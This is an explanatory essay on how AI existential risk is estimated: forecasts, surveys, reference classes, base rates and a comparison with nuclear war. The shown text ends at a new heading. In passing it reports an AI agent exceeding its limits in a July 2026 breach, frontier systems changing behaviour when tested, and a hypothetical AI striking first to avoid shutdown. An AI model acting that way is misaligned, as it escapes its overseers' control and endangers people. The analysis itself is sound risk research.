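The experiment changed the format and the examples at the same time. Percentages may lead people to choose a whole number between 1 and 99, which makes even the lowest answer fairly high. But someone who has just read about lightning and future presidents may feel that a sensible answer is one in millions. Readers who discussed the result on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested separating the two effects, for example by showing the same rare events as percentages. Until someone does that, there is little reason to treat either 2% or 1 in 30 million as what the public believes.

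The relative size of the risks changed much less than the estimates themselves when people gave odds instead of percentages. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes with percentages, and 50% with odds. People seem to have had a fairly steady sense that AI was a large part of the danger, but no steady sense of how large the danger was.

We don't know whether experts would change their answers as much. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, argued that most of the experts had already formed views and that superforecasters are more used to thinking in probabilities. That's plausible, but the effect was so big that even a small fraction of it would matter. If switching to odds lowered the experts' estimate by a factor of only 1,000, it would fall from 3% to about 1 in 33,000.

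### Whether governments should use these probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of AI existential risk. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, deducing the answer from an accepted theory, or offering a personal judgment. They think the first approach fails because no past cases are similar enough to AI extinction. Deduction works for asteroids, whose paths follow known physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop and how societies will respond. That leaves personal judgment, which a sceptic has no particular reason to share.

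A good record is normally a reason to trust someone's judgment, but even the final outcome would tell us very little about who judged extinction risk better. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' 1% over the experts' 6% by a factor of only 0.99 / 0.94, or about 1.05, and if it doesn't, no one will be left to compare the forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry about the use of this kind of forecasting in public policy, where a government may restrict what people can do because of a number that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to it as research, or to companies using it for their own decisions. For policy, they prefer measures that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

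Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities are useful even for unique events. They are more precise than words such as "unlikely", and they let people reason about cases without a clear reference class and stake their reputations on their forecasts. She adds that much of the value for policymakers comes from identifying precursors, the events that would probably come before a catastrophe. Hickman works for Metaculus, a forecasting platform, so she has an interest in forecasts being seen as useful. Her point about precursors is still a good one, because a forecast that an AI agent will break out of a test environment by a certain date can be checked within a year, whereas nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to use it.

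If the risk is too uncertain for anyone to show that it is high, nobody can show that it is low either, so a government that does nothing is still relying on a guess.

A policymaker can use these estimates without choosing one by checking whether the decision changes across the range. Suppose a safety measure would remove one hundredth of the risk of AI extinction. It would save about 300,000 lives on average under the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, and about 2.4 million under the experts' 3%. If saving 300,000 lives justifies the cost, the policymaker doesn't need to decide which group is right. Under the public's estimate of 1 in 30 million, the measure would save about three lives, and a policymaker who accepted that figure would have to reconsider it.

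Debate hasn't brought the estimates closer together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Some participants blamed the format. One remembered waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the topic in the meantime.

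A more intensive attempt to reach agreement also failed. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Each spent 25 to 100 hours on the project, but the two groups still disagreed strongly about the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The disagreement is therefore unlikely to be mainly due to a lack of time to understand the other side.

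### Forecasters' records

Shorter-term forecasts can at least be checked. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. This result gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate of the risk of AI extinction, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts, over the other.

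Forecasts of AI progress one year ahead have sometimes been very accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median predictions with results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, forecasters expected a top score of 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, they expected 60%, and the result was 72.6%. Their largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where their prediction was 20 percentage points too low.

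Over three years the errors could be much larger. In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, and its experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had expected slower progress in maths. One result can't prove that either group's forecasts are generally too slow, since events with an 8.6% chance do sometimes happen, but the 2.3% forecast is harder to explain that way.

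How much AI's success at maths should raise someone's estimate of extinction depends on why the estimate was low. A superforecaster who put the risk from AI at 0.38% because very capable systems seemed many decades away now has a strong reason to raise it. One who expected capable systems soon, but thought people would keep them under control, has learned much less, because success at maths doesn't test that belief.

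The tournament participants who were most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 shorter-term questions. This suggests that much of their disagreement is about whether AI will end in disaster, rather than what it will do in the next few years. The Olympiad result is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow AI progress, but it doesn't show that the highest estimates of doom are correct.

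### Counting the same catastrophe twice

AI, pandemics and nuclear war have separate rows in most lists, although one can cause another. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 4% chance of a catastrophe involving AI and a 3% chance of a catastrophic pandemic, and both figures include a 2% chance of a pandemic that someone creates with the help of AI. The total risk is 4 + 3 − 2 = 5%, but adding the two rows would give 7%.

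The overlap can also reverse the ranking without any change in the world or the forecaster's beliefs. If the forecaster counts the shared event only under AI, AI ranks higher, with 4% against 1% for a pandemic. If the forecaster counts it only as a pandemic, the pandemic ranks higher, with 3% against 2% for AI.

In a 2025 RAND study, Michael Vermeer and colleagues asked how AI could cause human extinction, looking at nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. Comparisons usually list nuclear war, pandemics and climate change separately from AI, so the overlap could be large. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* summarises the study as finding that extinction is possible but extremely difficult to bring about, and that pandemics are a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people, for example, would still leave 800,000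 alive.

Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seem to him more real and tangible concerns than AI doom. But his study makes these risks hard to separate, since an AI trying to kill everyone would probably have to use something like a pandemic. The study is about what is possible and doesn't give a probability to add to the table. It also can't rule out a route that nobody has thought of.

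Wars have the same problem. RAND researchers have described six ways AI could cause the next big war, though they think it probably won't. If AI did contribute to a nuclear war, a historian might reasonably blame the weapons, the governments or the software. RAND's 2024 assessment also discusses nuclear war and pandemics within its chapter on AI, so anyone who turns its chapters into a ranking has to decide where to count the deaths from them.

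The Delphi study has this difficulty within AI. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. The experts probably weren't predicting this, because their categories overlap. A cyberattack using a dangerous new AI system could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

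A simple rule is to decide whether to classify catastrophes by cause or by mechanism before estimating their probabilities. A list of causes would have a row for catastrophes that would not have happened without AI, including any such pandemics. A list of mechanisms would put every deadly disease under pandemics, whoever or whatever made it. Either list can work, as long as nobody takes the AI figure from one and the pandemic figure from the other.

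### Why 3% of researchers is not a 3% probability

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3.4% of answers named existential risk as the respondent's biggest worry about AI. The team, from University College London, emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, 3,718 of which answered this question. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

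This 3% isn't comparable to the tournament experts' 3% for AI extinction, because it is a share of people whereas theirs is a probability. Suppose every researcher thought AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction and that it was certain to spread misinformation. They could all name misinformation as their main worry, and the survey result for existential risk would be 0%. The question allows only one answer, so it has the same limitation as the poll in which 4% of Americans chose AI as the most likely cause of extinction.

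A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, asked for the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%. Critics wondered whether researchers who weren't worried had dropped out partway through. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that so few dropped out that the median would still be 5% even if they had all been the least concerned. That reply doesn't account for researchers who ignored the invitation. The London survey, which had a response rate of 7.6%, has the same weakness.

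O'Donovan and colleagues chose not to ask for probabilities because they think such questions treat researchers as having special knowledge of the future and hide how uncertain and varied their opinions are. That is a fair reason to ask about worries instead, but the answers can't be used to correct anyone's probability estimates. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by team member Karanam, gives the answer "Our survey suggests not" in its headline. But the survey shows that few researchers put this threat first, and someone can be quite concerned about their second-greatest worry.

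The 3.4% figure for existential risk depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Adding these to existential risk gives 12%, but the true share is probably lower because one answer could fall into up to three categories. Some of the people worried about malicious use may also have been thinking of an engineered pandemic. The survey is good evidence that AI researchers had many different worries in the summer of 2024, and that most of them thought first about what people would do with AI.

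## Choosing a reference class and working out a base rate

Estimates of the risk from AI vary so much partly because they rest on personal judgment. A forecaster who wants a firmer starting point can look at how often an outcome occurred in similar past cases. Those cases are the reference class, and the share of them with that outcome is the base rate. For example, if 3 of 200 dams of a certain design have failed, the base rate of failure is 1.5%.

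Every event belongs to many reference classes, and their base rates can be very different. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a 60-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will die this year. It could look at men of his age, at smokers or at marathon runners, and get a different answer each time. Men who share all these traits would be the closest match, but there may be too few of them to give a reliable rate. If the insurer keeps adding details, the class will eventually contain only him, with no past cases from which to work out a rate.

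Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every account of probability informative enough to guide decisions has its own version of the problem, not just accounts that define probability as a frequency, as many have thought. He solves part of the problem by treating all probabilities as conditional. The chance that the man dies given that he smokes and the chance that he dies given that he runs marathons can then both be correct. But Hájek concedes that this doesn't tell the insurer which one to use.

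Someone could estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is by treating AI as a new technology or as a new kind of intelligent agent. Both estimates may be good, but a person setting a budget would still have to choose between them or combine them.

### Inside and outside views

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team designing a course about decision-making for Israeli schools. Each member estimated how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years.

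Kahneman and Dan Lovallo told this story in a 1993 paper, and EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* uses curriculum design to explain the inside and outside views. The team had taken the inside view, which means predicting from the details of the case. The outside view, or reference class forecasting, means predicting from how similar cases turned out. The expert knew the record of other teams but hadn't thought of it when making his own estimate.

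The outside view worked well because other teams had done nearly the same job and someone remembered the results. Forecasters have no past AI catastrophes to consult, so they need a way to estimate a base rate from a record with no events.

### A base rate for something that has never happened

Dividing zero events by the number of cases gives a base rate of zero, which is far too confident when the record is short. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a rule that avoids this. After n trials without the event, it puts the chance of the event on the next trial at 1/(n + 2).

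The rule starts by treating every possible value of the unknown probability p, from 0 to 1, as equally plausible. The chance of getting through n trials without the event is (1 − p)^n, so a long quiet record makes high values of p implausible. Averaging p over all its possible values, with (1 − p)^n as the weight, gives

∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. With no trials at all the answer is 1/2, and after ten quiet trials it is 1/12. The rule assumes that p is the same in every trial and that one trial doesn't affect the next.

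Humans have existed for about 300,000 years without going extinct. If each year is a trial, the chance of extinction next year is about 1 in 300,000. For AI, a natural starting point is 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and helped set off the current boom. Fourteen years without an AI catastrophe give a 1 in 16 chance of one next year, which is nearly 19,000 times as high. Both estimates come from the same formula, so the difference is almost entirely due to the choice of reference class.

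The difference remains over a longer period. Under the same assumptions, the chance of at least one event in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1). For the 74 years to the end of 2100, that chance is 0.025% if the reference class is human history and 83% if it is the years since 2012.

Neither reference class is good. Almost all of those 300,000 years passed without computers, so they are weak evidence about AI. They are better evidence about natural dangers such as asteroids, although nobody would be here to look back on them if humanity had died out.

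The record since 2012 is so short that the rule's starting assumption has a large effect on the answer, and 1 in 16 reflects our ignorance more than it measures the risk. The rule would give the same chance to anything else that hasn't happened since 2012. For example, it would give 1 in 16 to an AI system killing between one and two million people next year, and another 1 in 16 to one killing between two and three million. The chances for twenty such ranges would add up to 125%, which is impossible.

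One reference class can sometimes be used to find a mistake in another. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds that disasters become rarer roughly in proportion to the share of the population they kill, and that those that kill 10% happen about once in 500 years. Extending that pattern to 100% would mean an extinction about every 5,000 years. At that rate, humanity's chance of lasting 300,000 years would have been about e^−60, or practically zero, so the pattern must break down somewhere before extinction. The number of known catastrophes also jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better technology should have made less common. Part of the increase probably comes from better record-keeping.

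### Freitas-Groff's reference classes for AI

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff made a much more thorough attempt in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). He collected dozens of base rates that might apply to superhuman AI, which would have broader and greater abilities than people. These are his figures for human extinction over 50 years.

| Reference class | What he counted | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
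|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Animals that died out after humans or invasive mammals arrived | 0 | 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Past inventions that could have seemed threatening | Inventions, none of which caused extinction | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Defective products | Car recalls, withdrawn drugs, recalled meat | 0.00000002% | 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
| Existing AI systems | Deaths in a database of AI incidents | 0 | 0.104% | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
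| Other proposed extinction threats | Asteroids, supernovas, biological attacks | 0 | 0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the reference class of newly capable species. People who worry about AI already use this comparison, often by pointing out that the fate of gorillas now depends on humans. If intelligent agents tend to seize resources, animals should show the same tendency. The comparison is weaker where disease or hunting caused the extinctions. It is also weaker because people design AI, whereas mammoths had no influence on how humans developed.

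Freitas-Groff gives the next-largest weight to other proposed extinction threats. A forecaster can use them to judge how hard it is to kill everyone, but an asteroid doesn't pursue a goal or respond when people try to stop it. He gives the remaining classes far less weight. He thinks existing AI systems are a particularly poor guide to extinction, because the database contains few fatal incidents and none of the curves he fitted to them passed a statistical test. He set all these weights by judgment and invites readers to change them in his spreadsheet.

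After choosing a reference class, a forecaster still has to decide which cases to count, and the same extinctions can give very different base rates. About half of the megafauna, or large animal species, died out shortly after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant newcomers, the base rate is 50%. But Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other great apes, so averaging over eight great ape species lowers the rate to 6.25%, and averaging over 450 primate species lowers it to 0.11%.

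By Freitas-Groff's figures, humans probably drove 62–80% of megafauna extinct in Australia and the Americas, where people arrived suddenly, compared with only 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. If sudden arrival caused the difference, how quickly AI overtakes people should affect which figure a forecaster uses.

For past inventions, Freitas-Groff uses a variant of Laplace's rule, 1/(2n + 2), which starts by treating probabilities near 0 and 1 as more plausible than those in between. After 14 years without an event, it gives 1 in 30, while Laplace's rule gives 1 in 16. His 50-year figures imply that he counted either nine broad categories of threatening invention, which gives 5%, or 81 separate inventions, which gives 0.6%. Counting every new kind of bomb separately makes the record longer and the estimated risk lower.

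That record is good evidence only against very high risks. If each of the nine categories had carried a 40% chance of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving them all would have been 0.6^9, or 1%. At 5% each, that chance would have been 63%, so the history of technology gives little reason to prefer an estimate of 0.1% to one of 5%.

### What the summary figures cover

Freitas-Groff puts the starting probability of human extinction from superhuman AI by 2070 somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. His summary also gives a much wider range, from about 8 in 100 billion to 50%, which a hurried reader could mistake for the probability of extinction. That range is for the share of resources that a newly capable species controls within 50 years, and it comes from only one reference class. An AI that controlled half the world's resources would be enormously important, but that isn't the same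 as a 50% chance of extinction, and people might still control the AI.

Assumptions about speed also affect this range. Freitas-Groff first estimated the share that a species eventually controls. His maximum of 100% came from extending the growth in human land use until no land was left. He then gave equal weight to two possibilities. AI might move as slowly as a biological species and take almost nothing in 50 years, or its computing speed might let it finish the whole process in that time. This halves every figure, reducing the maximum from 100% to 50%.

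The bottom of the range looks like an error. The smallest input he lists is 0.016%, the share of global biomass made up of humans and their domesticated organisms, and the largest number he divides by is 450. Dividing the first by the second gives an eventual share of about 4 in 10 million, more than 2,000 times the minimum he reports. His 50-year minimum is also about a thousandth of his 10-year minimum, although his method should produce larger shares over longer periods.

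The extinction figures contain a similar slip. The geometric mean for existing AI systems (0.139%) is higher than the highest estimate (0.104%), which is impossible for an average. Freitas-Groff seems to have copied the maximum from the 10-year results without adjusting it. He calls the work rough and non-academic, and these slips don't overturn his conclusion that a wide range of probabilities is compatible with history, but they are a good reason to check any single figure before quoting it.

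### Why the averages are so far apart

The estimates for the share of resources have an arithmetic mean of 5.99%, more than 400 times their geometric mean of 0.0141%.

A smaller example shows how this happens. Suppose one reference class gives 1 in 10 and another gives 1 in 1,000,000. The arithmetic mean adds the two and halves the result, which gives about 5%. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the square root:

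√(0.1 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

The arithmetic mean would still be 5% if the low estimate were zero. The geometric mean depends on the ratio between the estimates, so it is about 316 times smaller than the high estimate and 316 times larger than the low one. If extinction would kill 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 400 million using the arithmetic mean and about 2.5 million using the geometric mean.

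The right average depends on why the estimates differ. If only one of the two classes is right, and each is equally likely to be, the probability is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.000001, which is the arithmetic mean. If both are rough measurements of the same thing, and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean makes more sense. Reference classes for AI are mostly rival views of what AI is like, so the arithmetic mean is usually better for calculating an expected loss.

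However, a single far-fetched class with a high base rate can seriously distort a weighted arithmetic mean. A class with a base rate of 50% adds half a percentage point to the average even if its weight is only 1%, which is more than the superforecasters' entire estimate for extinction from AI. The geometric mean has the opposite problem, because a single zero makes the whole average zero. Freitas-Groff therefore replaces each zero with the next-lowest value before taking the geometric mean. He also averages odds instead of probabilities, which makes almost no difference when the numbers are small.

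His combined averages for extinction over 50 years are 3.75% (arithmetic) and 0.032% (geometric). The mean of "~0.03%-4%" in his summary is a range because he averaged the same evidence in two ways, not because he combined an optimistic estimate with a pessimistic one.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on unprecedented events

Averaging doesn't help if nothing in history resembles advanced AI closely enough to be a useful comparison. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued about this since the 2000s, and a book of their posts collects much of the debate.

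Hanson thinks economic history is a useful guide. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he modelled world output over two million years as a combination of hunting, farming and industry, each growing at its own steady rate. He later added the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. The number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years and the number of farmers every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles in about 15 years.

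Each of these modes grew between 57 and 267 times as fast as the one before. Dividing 15 years by those factors suggests that the next mode would double the economy every three weeks to three months. Yudkowsky reports Hanson's own extrapolation as one to two weeks. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson names machine intelligence as a possible cause of such a change. He uses the outside view to predict one of the biggest changes in history, although people often use it to argue that nothing dramatic will happen. He also warns that people who know a subject well like to explain why their case is an exception.

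Yudkowsky objects that this isn't really an outside view. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), he reserved the term for cases where you can look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried nearly the same thing. Picking analogies to support an argument doesn't count, he wrote, "even if you dress it up in statistical lingerie".

The dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* (2008) takes up Plato's argument that life must come from death, as waking comes from sleep. A critic asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns down and stays out. Neither side can settle the matter by insisting on the outside view, because they disagree about which reference class life belongs to. The critic also points out that engineers landed people on the Moon by calculating how the parts would behave, although there were no earlier Moon landings from which to work out a base rate.

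In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky calls disputes over which reference class to use "reference class tennis". The choice of class affects which future looks normal. One blogger had put the arrival of superhuman AI in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, which supposedly had never come true. Hanson compared it to the start of farming and industry. Yudkowsky says that if he had to choose, he would compare it to the origin of life and the point at which human design began to do what only evolution had done before.

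Yudkowsky proposes trusting a reference class only when the new case differs from the past cases no more than they differ from each other. A student's next homework assignment passes this test because the student has faced many similar deadlines. An AI that improves itself fails if the past cases are the rise of farming and industry. For events like that, he prefers to reason about causes and accept that his predictions will be vague.

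Hanson replied in the comments that the two views differ only in degree. He said that "intelligence" and "self-improving" are also abstractions that leave out details, and asked how well people had predicted things with them before. He also thought it unfair to accuse him of trying to end the discussion, since he had spent years answering Yudkowsky's other arguments.

Yudkowsky's test is a good one, and none of Freitas-Groff's classes clearly passes it. Superhuman AI differs from a recalled car far more than recalled cars differ from each other. The resulting percentages rest on analogy and deserve much less confidence than a failure rate for dams. But Hanson's question is a problem for Yudkowsky too. The Moon engineers had tested their parts and had seen similar calculations succeed. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting what a superhuman AI would do, so reasoning about causes could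 be just as unreliable as these analogies.

Freitas-Groff accepts that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large", but he doesn't think all classes are equally plausible. Listing the classes also shows what a forecast depends on. A forecaster who puts extinction above 50% and cites history as support has to rely mainly on what humans did to megafauna, and a critic can challenge that comparison.

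In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, complains that the term "outside view" has come to cover too many methods. People use it for reference classes, but also for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, or dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. The studies that gave the outside view its good reputation tested reference classes, so the other methods share a reputation they haven't earned. Kokotajlo recommends dropping the term and naming the method instead.

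Some readers of his post replied that people usually make their meaning clear, and that the real problem is saying "the outside view" as if there were only one. Still, naming the method takes little effort. "Extinction is unlikely on the outside view" could rest on a base rate of 1 in 300,000 or on a feeling that the idea is weird, and a sceptic can check only the base rate.

### Working out a base rate in practice

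If a foundation wants a starting probability of an AI disaster before it looks at more specific arguments, it should first specify the outcome and the period, for example human extinction caused by AI within 50 years of the first superhuman system. "AI catastrophe" is too vague, because product recalls and extinctions would then both seem to be suitable reference classes.

The next step should be to list several reference classes, including one that someone who disagrees would choose, and note which causes each class shares with AI. For newly capable species, the shared cause is competition with a more capable agent. Past inventions resemble AI in that people build them and can correct them after accidents. Asteroids share little with AI except the outcome, so they mainly help estimate how hard it is to kill everyone. A class that shares only a surface feature with AI, such as having appeared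 in films, should be dropped.

The foundation should then report the result for each class before any average. Freitas-Groff's arithmetic means would give about 7% for species, 4% for inventions and 0.005% for other extinction threats. If the same decision makes sense at both 0.005% and 7%, the foundation doesn't need an average. If it still wants one number, it should name the averaging method and the weights, so that readers can see how much the number depends on them.

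Finally, forecasters should state in advance what evidence would change their estimate. Evidence that danger is increasing raises every starting estimate but doesn't bring them much closer together. If a finding is five times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when it isn't, an estimate of 0.005% rises to about 0.025% and an estimate of 7% rises to about 27%. The higher estimate is still about 1,000 times the lower one.

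Evidence about which class fits can do more to narrow the gap. If AI systems repeatedly acquired money or computing power that people then failed to take back, the species class would deserve more weight. The class of past inventions would gain weight if, for years, engineers found serious faults and fixed them permanently, even as the systems became more capable than their makers. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is mixed evidence, because an agent exceeded its limits but people could still regain control.

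## Testing the comparison with nuclear war

An analogy is easy to apply too broadly because it needs only one past case, whereas a base rate needs many. Someone who says "AI is like nuclear weapons" may mean that AI could kill as many people, that a disaster is as likely, that the disaster would happen in the same way, or that the same treaties would help.

Testing an analogy starts with identifying the claim it supports, which will usually be about severity, probability, mechanism or remedy. The next step is to list the features the claim depends on and check whether the AI failure has each one. The analogy doesn't support any conclusion that rests on a missing feature. For example, "treaties limited nuclear weapons, so they can limit AI" is a claim about remedy. It holds only if inspectors can find what the treaty limits and rivals prefer limits to a race. It doesn't depend on AI having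 the explosive power of a nuclear weapon, so the lack of that power doesn't refute it.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and argues that many of their uses of the analogy don't need close similarity. It is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good reason to keep studying nuclear history after a conclusion fails the test, but it doesn't justify keeping the conclusion. No evidence could count against the analogy if similarities supported it and differences were treated as lessons.

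For probability, the comparison is of little use, because "as likely as nuclear war" only ties one very uncertain number to another.

### How many people a nuclear war would kill

The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945. Every larger figure for deaths in a nuclear war comes from a model. In a widely cited model published in Nature Food in 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia would kill about 360 million people directly. Smoke from burning cities would then block sunlight and ruin harvests, and more than 5 billion people could starve within two years. A war between India and Pakistan could starve more than 2 billion.

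The smoke is the most disputed step. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a regional war in 2018 and found that far less soot would rise high enough to stay in the air for years. Alan Robock and Owen Brian Toon, who both worked on the 2022 study, had earlier warned that even a small nuclear war could bring cold, starvation and mass deaths around the world, according to the Future of Life Institute's *X-risk News of the Week*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter* (2026) asks whether there is any threshold below which a limited exchange would not cause a nuclear winter, since nobody can guarantee that it would stay limited.

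Even the worst of these estimates would leave about 3 billion people alive, which would be a global catastrophe but not extinction. One reader of the forum post *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* suggests that the greatest existential threat from nuclear war may be a collapse of civilisation that permanently changes humanity's course. The reader admits that nobody knows how likely this is, or whether the change would be for the worse in the very long run.

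An AI failure can match nuclear war in severity only if it could lead to deaths on the same scale. An engineered pandemic could, and a permanent loss of control might, but invented court cases could not. Researchers can check each step in how nuclear war would cause mass death, from the number of warheads to the size of the harvest, whereas the route from loss of control to mass death depends on abilities that no AI system has yet shown. The comparison is therefore fair as a claim about how bad some AI failures could be, although the evidence for them is weaker.

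### Rivalry and false alarms

The comparison with nuclear war holds best for rivalry between states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names three dangers of an AI race between the United States and China: a country could lose the race, the race could start a war, or everyone could lose control of the AI. Past arms races had the first two dangers but not the third.

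An AI race could be even tenser than the nuclear one. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, points out that China deters the United States with about 600 warheads, 16% of the American total of 3,700. A small arsenal can deter because a few surviving warheads could still destroy cities. Leaders seem to see AI as a winner-take-all contest, so they would hardly feel safe with 16% of a rival's capability. They could also misjudge how far ahead the rival is. In the 1950s Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had far more bombers, and then far more missiles, than the United States, and Singer thinks these mistakes contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis.

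Still, according to Hatz, most scholars don't consider AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has uses throughout the economy. They are more willing to use the term for military AI.

Nuclear history also includes several false alarms. On 9 November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked their satellites and radar, which showed nothing. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. In both cases, people had enough time to doubt the warning.

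AI could leave leaders less time to recognize a false alarm. Singer says they have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and decide what to do, but that new missiles with AI-enabled navigation can evade sensors and cut this to less than 10. Suppose there are ten serious false alarms over several decades and people catch each one with 99% probability. The chance that they catch all ten is 0.99^10, or about 90%. If having less time lowers the probability for each alarm to 90%, the chance of catching all ten falls to about 35%.

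It is less clear whether governments would let AI make the decision itself. In a King's College London study that made headlines in February 2026, language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Singer thinks no leader would ever hand over such a decision, and notes that none of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military involved nuclear decisions. Rendall and colleagues are less confident. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system that could partly automate retaliation, and a weaker state that was losing ground might be tempted to do the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a war could also escalate through the interaction of automated systems, incomplete information and people under pressure, without any AI deciding to start it.

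AI could cause a nuclear war in these ways, but that doesn't make an AI failure similar to one. The most important difference is that a missile stays in its silo until a person launches it, while an AI agent can take harmful steps that nobody ordered. Petrov's false alarm ended safely because people did nothing, but doing nothing in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 would have let the agent continue.

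The same difference limits deterrence, which works by making a decision-maker afraid of the consequences. Deterrence may restrain a government considering using AI as a weapon, but it can't prevent an accident, and nobody knows whether it would work on an AI system with goals of its own. Rendall and colleagues describe a possible standoff in which people fear that an AI will gain power over them and the AI expects them to shut it down. Both might then have a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate. Two nuclear powers can end up in a similar standoff, but their missiles have no part in deciding whether to strike.

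### Uranium, chips and inspections

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so controlling these materials largely controls who can build one. The closest equivalent in AI is advanced chips. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who argue that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because they are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain.

| | Uranium and plutonium | AI chips | Trained models |
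|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count them? | Yes | Yes, if they can find them | Not reliably, because copying is easy |
| What gives them away? | Radiation | Large data centres give off a lot of heat | Very little |
| Does theft leave less behind? | Yes | Yes | No |

Sastry and colleagues themselves point out that chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they aren't radioactive, and that releasing a trained model has no nuclear parallel. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), other people can run it without repeating the training.

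Progress in AI also weakens a limit on chips. Suppose it takes 100,000 chips to train a dangerous model within three months, and better methods halve that number every year. After three years 12,500 chips are enough, so a treaty that allows each country 50,000 no longer prevents a country from training such a model. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't fall nearly as fast.

Inspecting a model is harder still. American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, and both governments knew what the number meant. Experts disagree about how to measure what AI systems can do, so there is no comparable number for a model. Inspection also doesn't change a warhead, but Rendall and colleagues note that frontier systems can often detect when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour as a result.

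Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, is more optimistic. He argues that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons, provided it focuses on hardware and governments prepare the methods early. That seems plausible for a treaty that limits the computing power used to train a model. A treaty that requires models to be safe would be harder to verify, because inspectors would need a reliable test of safety, which counting chips doesn't provide.

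### An IAEA for AI

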